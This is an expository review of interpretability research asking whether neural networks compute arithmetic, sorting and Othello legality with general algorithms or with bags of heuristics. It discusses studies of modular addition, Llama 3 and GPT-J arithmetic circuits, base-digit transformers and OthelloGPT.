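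In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both accounts described the neurons correctly but neither explained how the neurons worked together. They proposed a fuller account and tested it by turning it into a program that proves a minimum accuracy for a network. The program has to run faster than trying every pair, so it can succeed only by using real structure in the network. They applied it to 100 networks that all answered every pair correctly. The coset account never gave a guarantee above 0%. The new account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks, in about a third of the time needed to try every pair, but guaranteed nothing for roughly half.

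A weak guarantee isn't strong evidence against an explanation, because the translation into a proof may be too pessimistic. But Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that couldn't be using the coset method as described, and found effects in the same direction. So although the interventions could have refuted the coset account, their results gave it only limited support. And if having an algorithm required a proven match with a known method, about half of these perfectly accurate networks wouldn't have qualified.

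### One algorithm or several?

In 2025, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* proposed that the clock, the pizza and the coset method are all versions of one abstract algorithm. This algorithm is based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which describes when remainders for smaller numbers are enough to determine an answer, as in the example with 6. A prime number like 59 can't be split up this way, so the algorithm uses *approximate cosets*, sets of numbers that are close together on the dial for a given frequency. Modulo 6, 0 and 3 share a mark on the dial for frequency 2, so they form an exact coset. Modulo 7, no two numbers share a mark, but 3, 0 and 4 are next to each other. A neuron that responds to that part of the dial favours those three answers, and neurons with other frequencies narrow them down further.

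The evidence came from networks with one to four layers. In most settings, replacing the first layer's neurons with simple waves didn't reduce accuracy. When the modulus was 66, which has exact cosets, the networks tended to use the frequencies that produce them. But the definition of an approximate coset is broad enough to fit any neuron that responds in a wave, so the proposal is less informative than it may sound. The experiments covered only modular addition. For shuffles, the paper relied on the results of Stander and colleagues, and its claim about the groups in between is a conjecture.

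Several of the same researchers compared the clock and the pizza more directly in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They took all the neurons with the same frequency and plotted their combined inputs for every pair of numbers. The points should form a circle if the network adds angles before this stage, or fill a disc if it takes midpoints. They filled a disc in both kinds of network, including two trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of the clock and the pizza. The researchers also recorded which pair of numbers each neuron responded to most strongly in 703 trained networks. In both kinds of network, the two numbers were usually at or near the same place on the circle, and the overall patterns were almost indistinguishable. They concluded that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise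 naturally.

This challenges the middle of the account, where attention was supposed to help multiply the values. The earlier checks of the rotation formula still stand, because they concerned the neurons' outputs and the logits. The two kinds of network also differ. Zhong and colleagues measured how little the right answer's logit depended on the distance between the inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher scores mean less dependence. Their two main examples scored 0.17 and 0.85.

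Whether the clock and the pizza are the same algorithm depends on how much detail we include. They are the same if an algorithm is "place the numbers on circles and add up the scores from several frequencies", but different if it also specifies whether to add angles or take midpoints. A claim that two networks use the same algorithm, or different ones, is therefore vague unless the researcher states the level of detail.

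### Looking for what networks share

Researchers can train several networks and look for what they have in common, instead of choosing the level of detail in advance. *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) introduces a method for this called algorithmic core extraction. It searches for directions along which a network's activations both vary a lot between inputs and strongly affect the output. A small set of these directions is a *core* if the network can still do the task with only those directions and drops to near chance without them. Schiffman then fits a simple linear rule to how the values in the core change.

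Schiffman fitted a rule to how the core changed when the sum increased by 1 in three transformers that added modulo 53. Before the networks generalized, the rule had no clear pattern. When they generalized, it became a set of rotations, although the method didn't specify rotation in advance. The frequencies of the rotations differed between networks. This result doesn't settle the dispute over midpoints, because both the clock and the pizza end with values that rotate by roughly a fixed angle when the sum increases by 1.

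After the networks had learned the task, the core also grew from about 15 dimensions to 50 as they added more frequencies under continued weight decay, but it stayed small if weight decay was switched off. A researcher could therefore find quite different cores in the same network at different times, even though its answers were equally good.

Schiffman also applied the method to six language models, from GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) to Qwen2.5 (32 billion). In each model, the core for matching verbs to subjects had one dimension, which ran from singular to plural. Reversing it for "The key next to the cabinets" reduced the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. The positions of prompts along this dimension were correlated between models, at 0.62 to 0.94 for models from different families.

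In a harder task, the models had to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They needed a core at two places, the repeated name and the end of the sentence, with 16 to 143 dimensions in total. Reversing the core at either place made the models choose the wrong name. A linear rule predicted how a change at the repeated name would affect the end of the sentence. When Schiffman applied one model's rule to another model, it explained 60% of the effect on average, compared with 77% for the second model's own rule.

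These impressive similarities between very different models don't show that the models use a general algorithm. The agreement core shows where a model stores its decision about singular or plural, not how it reached it. A model that found the true subject and a model that usually picked the first noun could both store the result along the same dimension. Networks trained on similar text may well share heuristics too. Schiffman acknowledges that finding a necessary, sufficient and controllable part doesn't fully describe a mechanism.

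### Two ways to sort a list

The choice of detail has little effect on the verdict for the clock and the pizza, since both methods give the right answers. It matters much more for sorting. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues, October 2026) describes small transformers trained to put 16 different whole numbers in order. Each had two attention layers, although one is enough for the task. All of the networks learned to sort lists of 16 with perfect measured accuracy, but removing the second attention layer showed that there were two types. Single-stage networks were unaffected, while the accuracy of two-stage networks fell to about zero. On lists longer than 16, only the two-stage networks remained almost perfect.

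The random starting weights determined which type a network became. When the starting weights in both layers had a scale of 0.010, 26% of the networks became two-stage. Raising the scale in the second layer to 0.013 increased this to 100%, while raising it in the first layer to 0.012 instead reduced it to 0%.

Both types produce the sorted list by repeatedly looking for the next larger number. In a single-stage network, attention spreads over about 3.6 candidates on average, and later parts of the network choose among them. In a two-stage network, the first attention layer seems to set an upper limit for the second, which then only has to search between the current number and that limit. At typical gaps between numbers, the second layer focuses on the right number about 99.5% of the time, compared with 86% for the first layer.

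The single-stage networks have trouble when the numbers are close together. Close numbers are rare in a list of 16 but become common in longer lists, because more numbers have to fit into the same range. If we described both types of network only as "find the next larger number", we would treat them as the same algorithm and miss why one of them fails.

By the definition used here, the single-stage method is a heuristic despite its perfect test score, because it fails on some lists that are part of the original task. Single-stage networks fail on runs of consecutive numbers, such as 40 to 55 in a jumbled order, even when the list is short. Random testing would almost never reveal this, because if the numbers go up to 128, only 113 of the roughly 10²⁰ possible sets of 16 are completely consecutive. The networks also fail on longer lists, but that alone wouldn't make the method a heuristic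 if the task was only ever to sort 16 numbers.

The method with more stages is not always the more general one. When Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same kind of network to find the smallest number in a list, the two-stage networks did worse on long lists because they struggled when many numbers were close to the smallest. The single-stage networks handled those lists better but had more trouble with repeated numbers.

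The two-stage sorting method is a better candidate for a general algorithm, but the evidence for it still differs in kind from the evidence for rotation. Gatmiry and colleagues tested the method on many lists and explained part of how it works, but they did not write it down as a procedure and prove that it sorts every list.

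## On what evidence was arithmetic in language models called a bag of heuristics?

The networks that sorted lists or did modular addition were each trained on a single task. Language models learn arithmetic while learning to predict all kinds of text, so their methods may be much less tidy. In October 2024, Nikankin and colleagues looked inside four language models and concluded that they do arithmetic with a bag of heuristics rather than a general algorithm or memorized answers.

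The models were two versions of Meta's Llama 3, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and two older models, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J. None had extra training in arithmetic. Every prompt had four tokens, as in "226 − 68 =", and the numbers ran from 0 to 300. The answer had to be a single token, so the models could not write down any steps. Division ignored the remainder, so 45 ÷ 4 was 11.

| Model | + | − | × | ÷ |
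|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Llama 3 70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

Pythia and GPT-J could hardly do the arithmetic. Their division scores look better mainly because the answer is 0 whenever the second number is larger, as it is in about half the problems. Most of the detailed evidence comes from Llama 3 8B.

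### Finding the neurons that matter

The researchers began with activation patching, using only problems that the model got right. For 226 − 68, for example, they replaced the activations of one component at a time with those from an unrelated problem, such as 21 + 17. They then measured how much the probability of 158 fell and that of 38 rose.

Few attention heads in Llama 3 8B had much effect on arithmetic. Six were enough for addition, subtraction or division, and 20 for multiplication. All four operations used the same three heads, which copied the first number, the operator and the second number, respectively, to the position of the equals sign. Neurons at that position did the rest of the computation, from about layer 16 of 32 onwards. A probe could recover the answer accurately only from that position and those layers.

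When the researchers replaced everything outside this circuit with average values, its faithfulness was 0.96. The underlying score was the right answer's logit divided by the highest logit, so 0.96 doesn't mean the circuit got 96% of the answers right. For example, if the right answer was 158, a circuit that gave 158 a logit of 19.5 and 168 a logit of 20 would score 0.975 but answer wrongly.

They then patched individual neurons. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of the total, were enough for high faithfulness. Roughly 45% of the neurons important for each operation were unique to it, so the researchers defined a separate circuit of 3,200 neurons for each of the four operations.

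### Matching neurons with rules

To see what a neuron responded to, the researchers plotted its activation for every pair of numbers. Many plots had stripes or bands. One neuron in layer 24 was most active in subtraction problems whose results lay between 150 and 180. A neuron's output weights show which answers it makes more likely, and in many cases these matched the answers at which the plot showed it was most active. The researchers called such neurons direct heuristics. Other neurons responded to just one of the two numbers and seemed to pass information on to later layers. The researchers called these indirect heuristics.

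From the plots they drew up a list of rule types:

- A number or the result lies in a certain range.
- A number or the result leaves a certain remainder, such as 2 when divided by 5.
- A number or the result has certain digits, such as 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place.
- The two numbers are equal.
- The result is one of two to four unrelated values (for division only).

A program then compared every important neuron with every rule. For example, the rule "the first number leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5" fits 18,060 of the possible addition problems. The program compared these with the 18,060 problems on which a neuron was most active, and counted the neuron as matching the rule if the two sets shared at least 60% of their problems. For rules about the result, the program first multiplied the neuron's activation by the weight the neuron gives to the right answer.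 A neuron could match several rules, and 91% of the 3,200 neurons matched at least one.

That figure is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers had no correct labels to check against, so they chose the 60% threshold by estimating by eye how many false matches and misses it produced. The threshold is also stricter for some rules than for others. A neuron that fired at random would share about 20% of its list with the rule above, but about 50% with "the first number is even". There were also many rules to try, including 83 possible remainders for each number and for the result.

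The labels can also be imprecise. One neuron in layer 31 most strongly favoured the answers from 250 to 259. The program matched it with "result from 240 to 270", "result from 250 to 300" and "result has 5 in the tens place", though "result in the 250s" would be a simpler and closer match.

### Removing the rules

The ablations are better evidence because they could have shown that the labels were irrelevant. In the first experiment, the researchers switched off all the neurons that matched a given rule. They then tested the model on 100 problems that fitted the rule and 100 that didn't, all of which it had previously answered correctly. Accuracy on the problems that fitted the rule fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it usually fell less on the others.

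Accuracy didn't collapse, which suggests that not every rule is indispensable. Nikankin and colleagues gave two reasons. Some neurons respond to only a portion of the problems their rule describes, and several unrelated rules support each problem, so if one fails, the others can still produce the right answer.

The second experiment therefore removed several rules at once. For each problem, the researchers identified the rules that applied and switched off the neurons that best matched them. This reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules didn't apply. The researchers could thus predict which neurons mattered for a problem using only the problem and the neurons' labels.

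Both experiments support the claim that these neurons affect the model's answers roughly as their labels describe, but they don't distinguish a bag of heuristics from an exact algorithm spread over many neurons, like the one in the two-layer network that added modulo 23. Switching off the neurons that favoured the right answer would presumably have reduced that network's accuracy too.

The researchers also looked at Pythia 6.9B during training, from step 23,000 to step 143,000. The final set of heuristic neurons built up gradually. At each earlier stage, the neurons that lasted to the end accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristic neurons' total contribution. Switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage, so the researchers found no sign of an earlier mechanism that the heuristics replaced. In modular addition, by contrast, rotation had slowly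 replaced memorized answers. But the evidence from Pythia has obvious weaknesses. The analysis starts only once the model was reasonably good at arithmetic, and even the final model got just 30% of additions right.

### Numbers on a helix

A few months later, *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) argued instead that GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B all use the clock method to add two numbers from 0 to 99. With smaller numbers and a short instruction in the prompt, GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

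They found that the models store numbers in a helix, a shape like a spiral staircase. If each turn of the staircase takes ten steps, then steps 8, 18 and 28 are directly above one another. The models' version has one straight direction for size and four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Nine values describe each number, one for its size and a sine and a cosine for each circle.

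To test whether a model uses a helix to represent numbers when it adds, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced the activation at that number with one calculated from the helix for the right number. In GPT-J, this raised the logit of the intended answer by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation for the right number. Using the nine directions along which the activations varied most gave 6.13, and a nine-term polynomial gave 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no effect. These results are strong evidence that GPT-J uses something close to the helix as its input for addition.

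They then traced the calculation through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the last position. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 turn these into a helix for the sum, and neurons in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into logits. About 1% of the neurons were enough to get 80% of the problems right. When they replaced the inputs to these neurons with values calculated from fitted waves, the model kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

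They could not explain how the model gets from the helices for the two numbers to the helix for their sum. They suspected that it uses the trigonometric identities of the clock method, but couldn't find that calculation in the model. This gap is serious because the missing step is the addition itself. If a model stores all numbers on a helix, it will presumably store a sum on one too, whether it found the sum by rotation, a lookup table or a large set of rules. The helix for the sum is therefore much weaker evidence of how the model adds than of how it stores the answer.

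The two accounts also rest mainly on different models. Kantamneni and Tegmark worked out the details in GPT-J because its neurons are simpler. In Llama 3.1 8B, the helix for the sum had a weaker effect, and they thought this model probably used modified algorithms. Nikankin and colleagues' best evidence came from Llama 3 8B, a close relative of that model. In GPT-J, the helix also explained less when the task was to divide by 5, multiply by 1.5 or solve a simple equation, and on those tasks it did worse than the nine general directions.

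### One mechanism described twice?

Much of the disagreement may be about how to describe what neurons do. Suppose a neuron's activation is a smooth wave that peaks whenever the first number leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark would call it periodic, with a period of 5. The matching program used by Nikankin and colleagues would select the 20% of problems with the strongest activation. The first number leaves a remainder of 2 in all of them, so the program would give the neuron a perfect score for the remainder rule. The program uses only the order of the activations, so it discards the shape of the wave.

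The reverse confusion is also possible. A neuron that fires only for numbers ending in 8 switches on and off abruptly, but it does so every 10 numbers, so a Fourier transform will show a period of 10.

Some rules have no counterpart on the helix, though. The rule "between 150 and 180" doesn't repeat, and relates more to the helix's straight direction. Rules based on remainders after dividing by 3, 7 and 13 don't correspond to any of the helix's four circles. Nikankin and colleagues regarded periodic features as one part of a more complex mechanism.

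*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct evidence that the descriptions of arithmetic as heuristics and as an algorithm overlap. The researchers found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that fall into separate groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Switching off these neurons, 0.2% of the layer, reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the layer's other neurons instead left accuracy at 86%, and most of the new errors came when both numbers were large.

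The same neurons help to answer questions such as "what month is six months after August?" August is the eighth month, so the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later turns 14 into February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activations from month questions into ordinary addition problems, the model gave the predicted number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases. The extra 100 is expected because all six periods divide 100, so these features can't distinguish 14 from 114.

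One neuron in the period-5 group is an especially clear example of both a remainder heuristic and a periodic feature. Each neuron in this model multiplies two signals. In questions about the time of day, one of this neuron's signals responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the other responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. The neuron is therefore active for "six hours after 15:00". On its own, it looks like the entry 0 + 1 = 1 in a small lookup table for remainders after dividing by 5, but it also contributes to the group's total, which points to the right place on a circle. So for these neurons, at least, a remainder heuristic and a periodic feature are the same thing. On plain addition, however, both signals in all 28 neurons responded to both numbers, which makes individual neurons harder to read as table entries.

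The labels also don't show when the addition takes place. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) applied the same matching program to the addition neurons of Llama 3 8B, and nearly four fifths of the labels concerned the result rather than the two numbers being added. A neuron in layer 29 that responds to "result ends in 8" might help compute the last digit, or it might read that digit from a sum that earlier layers have finished and help turn it into a token. Kantamneni and Tegmark think the late layers of GPT-J do the latter. Naganna and colleagues found that a probe first recovered more than half of the answers at layer 19, and that it recovered 92% at layer 29. The answer therefore seems to become clearer over many layers, which doesn't fit neatly with either a single adding step or a long series of independent contributions from heuristics.

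### A bag that is always right

Suppose the model is computing 226 − 68 and three rules fire: the result is between 150 and 180, it ends in 8, and it leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The numbers in that range that end in 8 are 158, 168 and 178. They leave remainders of 2, 0 and 1 when divided by 3, so only 158 satisfies all three rules.

Although these rules all describe the result, each can be worked out from the two numbers without finishing the subtraction. The last digits, 6 and 8, mean that the result ends in 8. When divided by 3, 226 leaves a remainder of 1 and 68 leaves 2, so the result leaves 1 − 2 = −1, which is equivalent to a remainder of 2. A number in the 220s minus a number in the 60s is always between 151 and 169, which is an even narrower range.

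The same approach works for any two numbers. Knowing each number rounded down to the nearest ten narrows the result to 19 consecutive values. At most two of these have the right last digit, and they leave different remainders when divided by 3 because they are 10 apart. For numbers below 300 and results that aren't negative, this takes 30 range rules, 10 last-digit rules and 3 remainder rules. If every rule that fires adds one point to each answer it allows, the right answer always gets three points and no other answer gets more than two.

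These 43 rules always give the correct answer, while a complete lookup table would need 45,150 entries. Together they meet the definition of a general algorithm, even though each is simple and they can fire in any order. Modular addition needs even less variety. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* proposes a scheme in which the neurons need only a small number of randomly chosen frequencies, and that number grows with the logarithm of the modulus.

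So if a bag of heuristics is to contrast with an algorithm, there has to be something wrong with the set of rules.

### What is wrong with the observed set?

If the remainder rule fails to fire in the example above, 158 and 168 have two points each, and the model may well output the wrong one. GPT-J often makes errors of this kind. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that 45.7% of its wrong numerical answers were too low by exactly 10 and 27.9% were too high by exactly 10. They also found that the final logits rise and fall with a period of 10, so answers 10 away from the right one also get high scores. They had first suspected that the model was failing to carry. That would make answers that are 10 too low more common when the units digits add up to 10 or more, but they found no significant difference.

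Nikankin and colleagues tested two explanations for the errors of Llama 3 8B, using 50 problems it got right and 50 it got wrong. The first was that the model had too few rules for some problems. They found no support for this, since the problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right. The second was that the model had the right rules but they worked poorly, either because the neurons failed to fire or because they gave the right answer too little weight. As expected under this explanation, the heuristic neurons added less to the right answer's logit when the model was wrong, but the difference was slight.

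Imperfect firing is easy to find in individual neurons. Feucht and colleagues describe two such neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. On month questions, one fires when an even and an odd number give an odd sum, and the other fires for even sums of two even numbers, but not of two odd numbers. When the researchers switched off just these two neurons, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers that were odd when the correct answer was even, or the reverse.

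It is less clear that such failures make the whole mechanism a heuristic. A person who knows column addition will occasionally write down the wrong digit, and we don't conclude that they were using rules of thumb. Similarly, a complete set of rules that sometimes fire too weakly would be an algorithm with unreliable parts, whereas a set that can't distinguish certain answers even when every rule works would be a heuristic. The error test slightly favours unreliable parts, which fits poorly with the paper's conclusion. But the test used only 100 problems and counted neurons using very rough labels, and even many matching neurons may not together single out one answer.

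Nikankin and colleagues had good evidence that the model doesn't carry out a perfectly reliable procedure, since it gets 16% of multiplications wrong. They also showed that many of its neurons respond to simple numerical patterns and that these neurons are important. They did not show that the rules would still give wrong answers if every neuron fired exactly according to its label. To test this, someone would have to write the full set of rules, with their weights, as a program, run it, and see which problems it got wrong.

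Some researchers go further and suggest that neural networks consist entirely of composed heuristics. On this view, each layer contains many simple functions learned from the training data, later layers use their outputs, and anything that looks like reasoning comes from long chains of these functions. Critics reply that no evidence could refute this, because any computation can be broken down into simple functions if you allow enough of them. You can know that a computer is made of logic gates, each easy to understand, and still know almost nothing about what the computer is doing. The idea could be tested if it came with limits, for example that each heuristic depends on fewer than five others. Its defenders answer that it already includes one claim that could turn out to be false, namely that people will be able to understand the pieces.

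The two sides have argued over how GPT-4 decodes messages in which every letter is shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 was best at shifts of 13, which are by far the most common in online text, as expected if it had learned special cases. But when it wrote out its steps, it was also much better at shifts of 1 than their rarity would suggest, and it tended to do worse as the shifts grew. This looks like a general procedure that sometimes makes mistakes, with more chances to make them on longer shifts. Someone who favours heuristics can reply that "move one letter along" is itself a simple rule, which the model can repeat only a limited number of times. The two sides are then describing almost the same mechanism, and mostly disagree about whether to call it an algorithm.

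### Other models and other prompts

The models in the original study date from 2021 to 2024 and are small by current standards, and most later work has continued to use the Llama 3 family. Naganna and colleagues found that three models in that family, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, use many of the same neurons whether a problem appears in symbols, in Python code or as a short story. In Llama 3 8B, they took addition and subtraction problems that the model got right in another form but wrong in symbols. Copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected over 97% of the errors, while copying those of random neurons corrected almost none.

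The researchers concluded that the two forms use the same circuit in different states. That is plausible, but the successful run already contained the right answer, so the result mainly shows that these neurons carry the answer, which they would do under either account. The neurons' labels were also less stable than the neurons themselves. Averaged over the four operations, only 30.6% of the shared neurons in Llama 3 8B got exactly the same rule types in all three forms, though the sets of types overlapped much more than chance would predict.

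The evidence from Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, seems closer to the original account. To add 36 and 59, the model estimates that the sum is near 92 and separately works out from the 6 and the 9 that it ends in 5. Together these give 95. Few of the model's internal features represent the complete answer until the last layers.

How a model divides numbers into tokens may also affect its method. Llama 3 reads 226 as a single token, whereas column subtraction requires separate digits. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledged that their conclusion might differ for models that read one digit at a time. But a model may process digits separately even when its input doesn't split them. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes different circuits for different digit positions and confirms their roles by intervening on them. This is closer to the school method than a bag of unrelated rules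 would be. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) lists such digit-by-digit pathways alongside the heuristics account and treats the question as open.

Nikankin and colleagues also chose the rule types, starting from patterns they could recognize in the plots. They couldn't clearly identify the patterns of the 9% of neurons that matched no rule type. Those neurons might follow other heuristics, or they might be part of a procedure that nobody thought to look for, as happened with multiplication modulo 113 before Nguyen renumbered the inputs.

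All these experiments studied answers that the model gave without writing out its working. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described adding the units, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which isn't what it had done internally. A model that writes out those steps before answering might follow them, because each digit it writes becomes part of the input for the next.

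## What does a known algorithm add to the verdict, and what is missing in open-ended language?

Researchers can argue in detail about how Llama 3 subtracts 68 from 226 because they know how to subtract. They can compare the network's computation to column subtraction, their *reference algorithm*, which is a procedure known to give the right answer on every input of a task. This comparison relies on four things that are easy to confuse.

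Most obviously, a known algorithm gives the right answer for every input, including inputs that nobody has tried. It also has named intermediate quantities, such as the carry in column addition, which a researcher can look for among the activations. It applies to a definite domain, so we know which inputs belong to the task. Its length gives a standard of economy, so we can say that a complete table of sums is clearly wasteful compared with column addition.

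Different verdicts need different parts of this.

| To conclude that a network... | a researcher needs... |
|---|---|
| gives wrong answers | the right answer for each input |
| follows one particular algorithm | named intermediate quantities |
| uses a heuristic, and not a correct method for a narrower task | the boundary of the domain |
| uses an algorithm, and not a complete lookup table | a standard of economy |

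The task's boundary matters for the single-stage sorting networks, for example, because their failures on lists longer than 16 count against them only if the task includes such lists. The standard of economy is looser than the other three because column addition shows that a short correct method exists, but not that it is the shortest.

### Looking for named steps

The formula for a digit in another number base has unusually clear intermediate steps. In base 16, the number 200 is 12 sixteens and 8 ones. To get the number of sixteens, you divide 200 by 16, round 12.5 down to 12, and take the remainder after dividing by 16, which is still 12. In general, the digit in position D of a number N in base B is

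⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

where position 0 is the ones, the half-brackets mean rounding down, and "mod B" means taking the remainder after dividing by B. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained three 10-layer transformers on this task, with N up to 999 and B from 2 to 30. On combinations of N and B that were not in the training data, the networks got 99.83% of the digits right.

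The formula gives four quantities to look for: B^D, the quotient N/B^D, the rounded quotient and the final digit. At the position where the network reads D, a linear probe explained nearly all the variation in B^D and 96% of the variation in both versions of the quotient. The final digit was easiest to recover in the last layers, at the positions that produce the answer. This is roughly what you would expect if the network worked through the formula step by step.

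The researchers then checked whether the probes could succeed even if the network hadn't learned to compute these quantities. A linear formula applied directly to N, B and D explained only 25% of the variation in B^D and 50% in the quotients, so the network did make them easier to read. But the probes also did well on untrained networks with random weights, in some cases nearly as well as on trained ones, so being able to read a quotient from a network doesn't show that it learned to compute one.

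To find out what the trained networks used, Darade and Thorat patched only the information that the output positions read from D's position. Suppose a network is given N = 200, B = 16 and D = 1, where the answer is 12, and the experimenter substitutes the information from a run with N = 100. Since 100 is 6 sixteens and 4 ones, the answer should change to 6 if the output positions get the quotient from D's position. Substitutes that differed only in N, or only in B, never changed the answer, while those that differed only in D produced the answer for the new D 99.84% of the time. Although the quotient was readable at D's position, the output positions used the information from there only to select which digit to report.

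A wider search suggested that information about N, B and D travels mostly along separate routes and comes together only at the output positions. A circuit with about a fifth of the possible connections still got 93.4% of the digits right. Darade and Thorat didn't work out how the output positions combine the three numbers, so the network may well divide and take remainders there. The training may also have discouraged earlier division, because it presented N, B and D in all six orders, and each position in this kind of transformer can't use tokens that come later in the input. D comes last in only two of the six orders, so in the other four its position can't hold the quotient, whereas combining the numbers at the output works in all six.

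Researchers needed the formula to know which quantities to probe for and which answer a substitution should produce, even though the networks didn't follow it where the probes suggested they did. The missing steps don't make the networks' method a heuristic, since a task can have several correct algorithms.

### When right answers prove too little

As with addition, a complete table of answers would be correct on the whole domain of the base-digit task, so only the standard of economy counts against it.

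Computer scientists have a similar problem with circuits. A circuit has a fixed number of input wires, so adding longer numbers takes a different circuit, and the circuit for 11 digits need not resemble the one for 10. They therefore ask whether a single short program could generate the right circuit for every length. Similarly, a thousand rules in a network that look like special cases amount to an algorithm if one short description generates them all and together they always give the right answer.

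Tests are also limited because any finite set of right answers fits many different functions. The philosopher Saul Kripke illustrated this in 1982 with an invented operation called *quus*, where x quus y equals x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. Someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 has given exactly the answers that quus requires, so their past answers don't show whether they meant addition and should now answer 68 + 57 with 125, or meant quus and should answer 5.

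The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes the replies that Kripke considered and rejected. One reply is that the person is disposed to answer 125. But people have no disposition to add numbers too large for them to handle, and we can redefine quus so that it differs from addition only for those numbers. Kripke also rejected appeals to the simplicity of addition and to a machine whose workings embody addition.

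A neural network's weights settle part of the puzzle, because they determine the output for every input the network can accept. A researcher can run the network on 68 + 57 or, for addition modulo 113, on every possible pair. But the weights don't determine whether an output of 5 would be a mistake, and examining the network more closely wouldn't settle that. The same output is correct for quus, and we call it wrong because we wanted the network to add.

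Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply the argument to language models in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*. They conclude that success on a finite benchmark, even one with unusual inputs, doesn't establish that a model has learned a rule. In their tests, models added almost perfectly at the lengths they had seen in training, but their accuracy collapsed on longer numbers. Barman and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had not learned the rule, since the rule for addition doesn't change with length. That inference is reasonable but not decisive, because work they cite shows that performance on longer numbers also depends strongly on how a model represents positions. A model that can't tell the thirtieth digit from the thirty-first will fail whatever rule it applies.

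### Legal moves in Othello

The board game Othello shows how a correct method can look like a bag of heuristics. Two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal if the square is empty and a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of the opponent's discs runs from it to one of the player's own discs. The discs in between then change colour. OthelloGPT is an 8-layer transformer trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. It receives only the list of moves, not the board or the rules, and predicts the next move.

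The model's top choice is illegal only about 0.01% of the time. But it also gives some probability to other moves, and Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found in *From States to Dynamics* that the total probability it gives to illegal moves rises to 7.1% near the end of the game.

Researchers have found that OthelloGPT first computes whether each square is empty, holds the current player's disc or holds the opponent's, and then uses this board to find the legal moves. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) studied both stages. They suspected that the model relies on many independent rules about small parts of the board, though they couldn't rule out that it had also learned a single compact algorithm.

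In the second stage, many neurons are active when one of a few particular lines of discs makes a move legal. The board has 1,036 such patterns, with 15 to 18 for each square where a player can move. Lin and colleagues found neurons in layers 4 to 6 that detected about three quarters of these patterns almost perfectly. When they switched off such neurons in layers 3 to 6, the probability of the corresponding move fell by an average of only 1.5%, so no single neuron seems essential.

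In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) later described neurons with small decision trees, which make a few yes-or-no checks of the board. The trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. When the researchers replaced well-described neurons with the outputs of their trees, the model still predicted legal moves accurately, but removing the neurons or fixing them at their average activations made it much less accurate. This is good evidence that the trees capture what these neurons do, though more than half of the layer's neurons still lack a good description.

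The local patterns don't by themselves make the method a heuristic. If the board is known, checking all the patterns for a square always gives the right verdict on that square, because a move there is legal exactly when at least one of them is present. A one-sentence rule also generates the whole list of patterns. A programmer could write a loop that looks outward from each empty square in eight directions, then run it on hardware that makes every check at once. Someone who examined the hardware would find hundreds of separate local checks and no loop.

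The first stage is a better candidate for a heuristic. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that legality depends on the arrangement of discs across the whole board, not on any simple feature of the last move. That arrangement depends on the whole game so far. Lin and colleagues found a rule for updating it that is roughly "if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, treat B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's". The rule wrongly fires in some positions where B4 or C4 belongs to the current player, and later layers have to correct the mistake. It is therefore a heuristic by the definition used here, though the corrected result may be right. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* tested one specific set of rules for flipped discs and reports mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons carry out readable rules.

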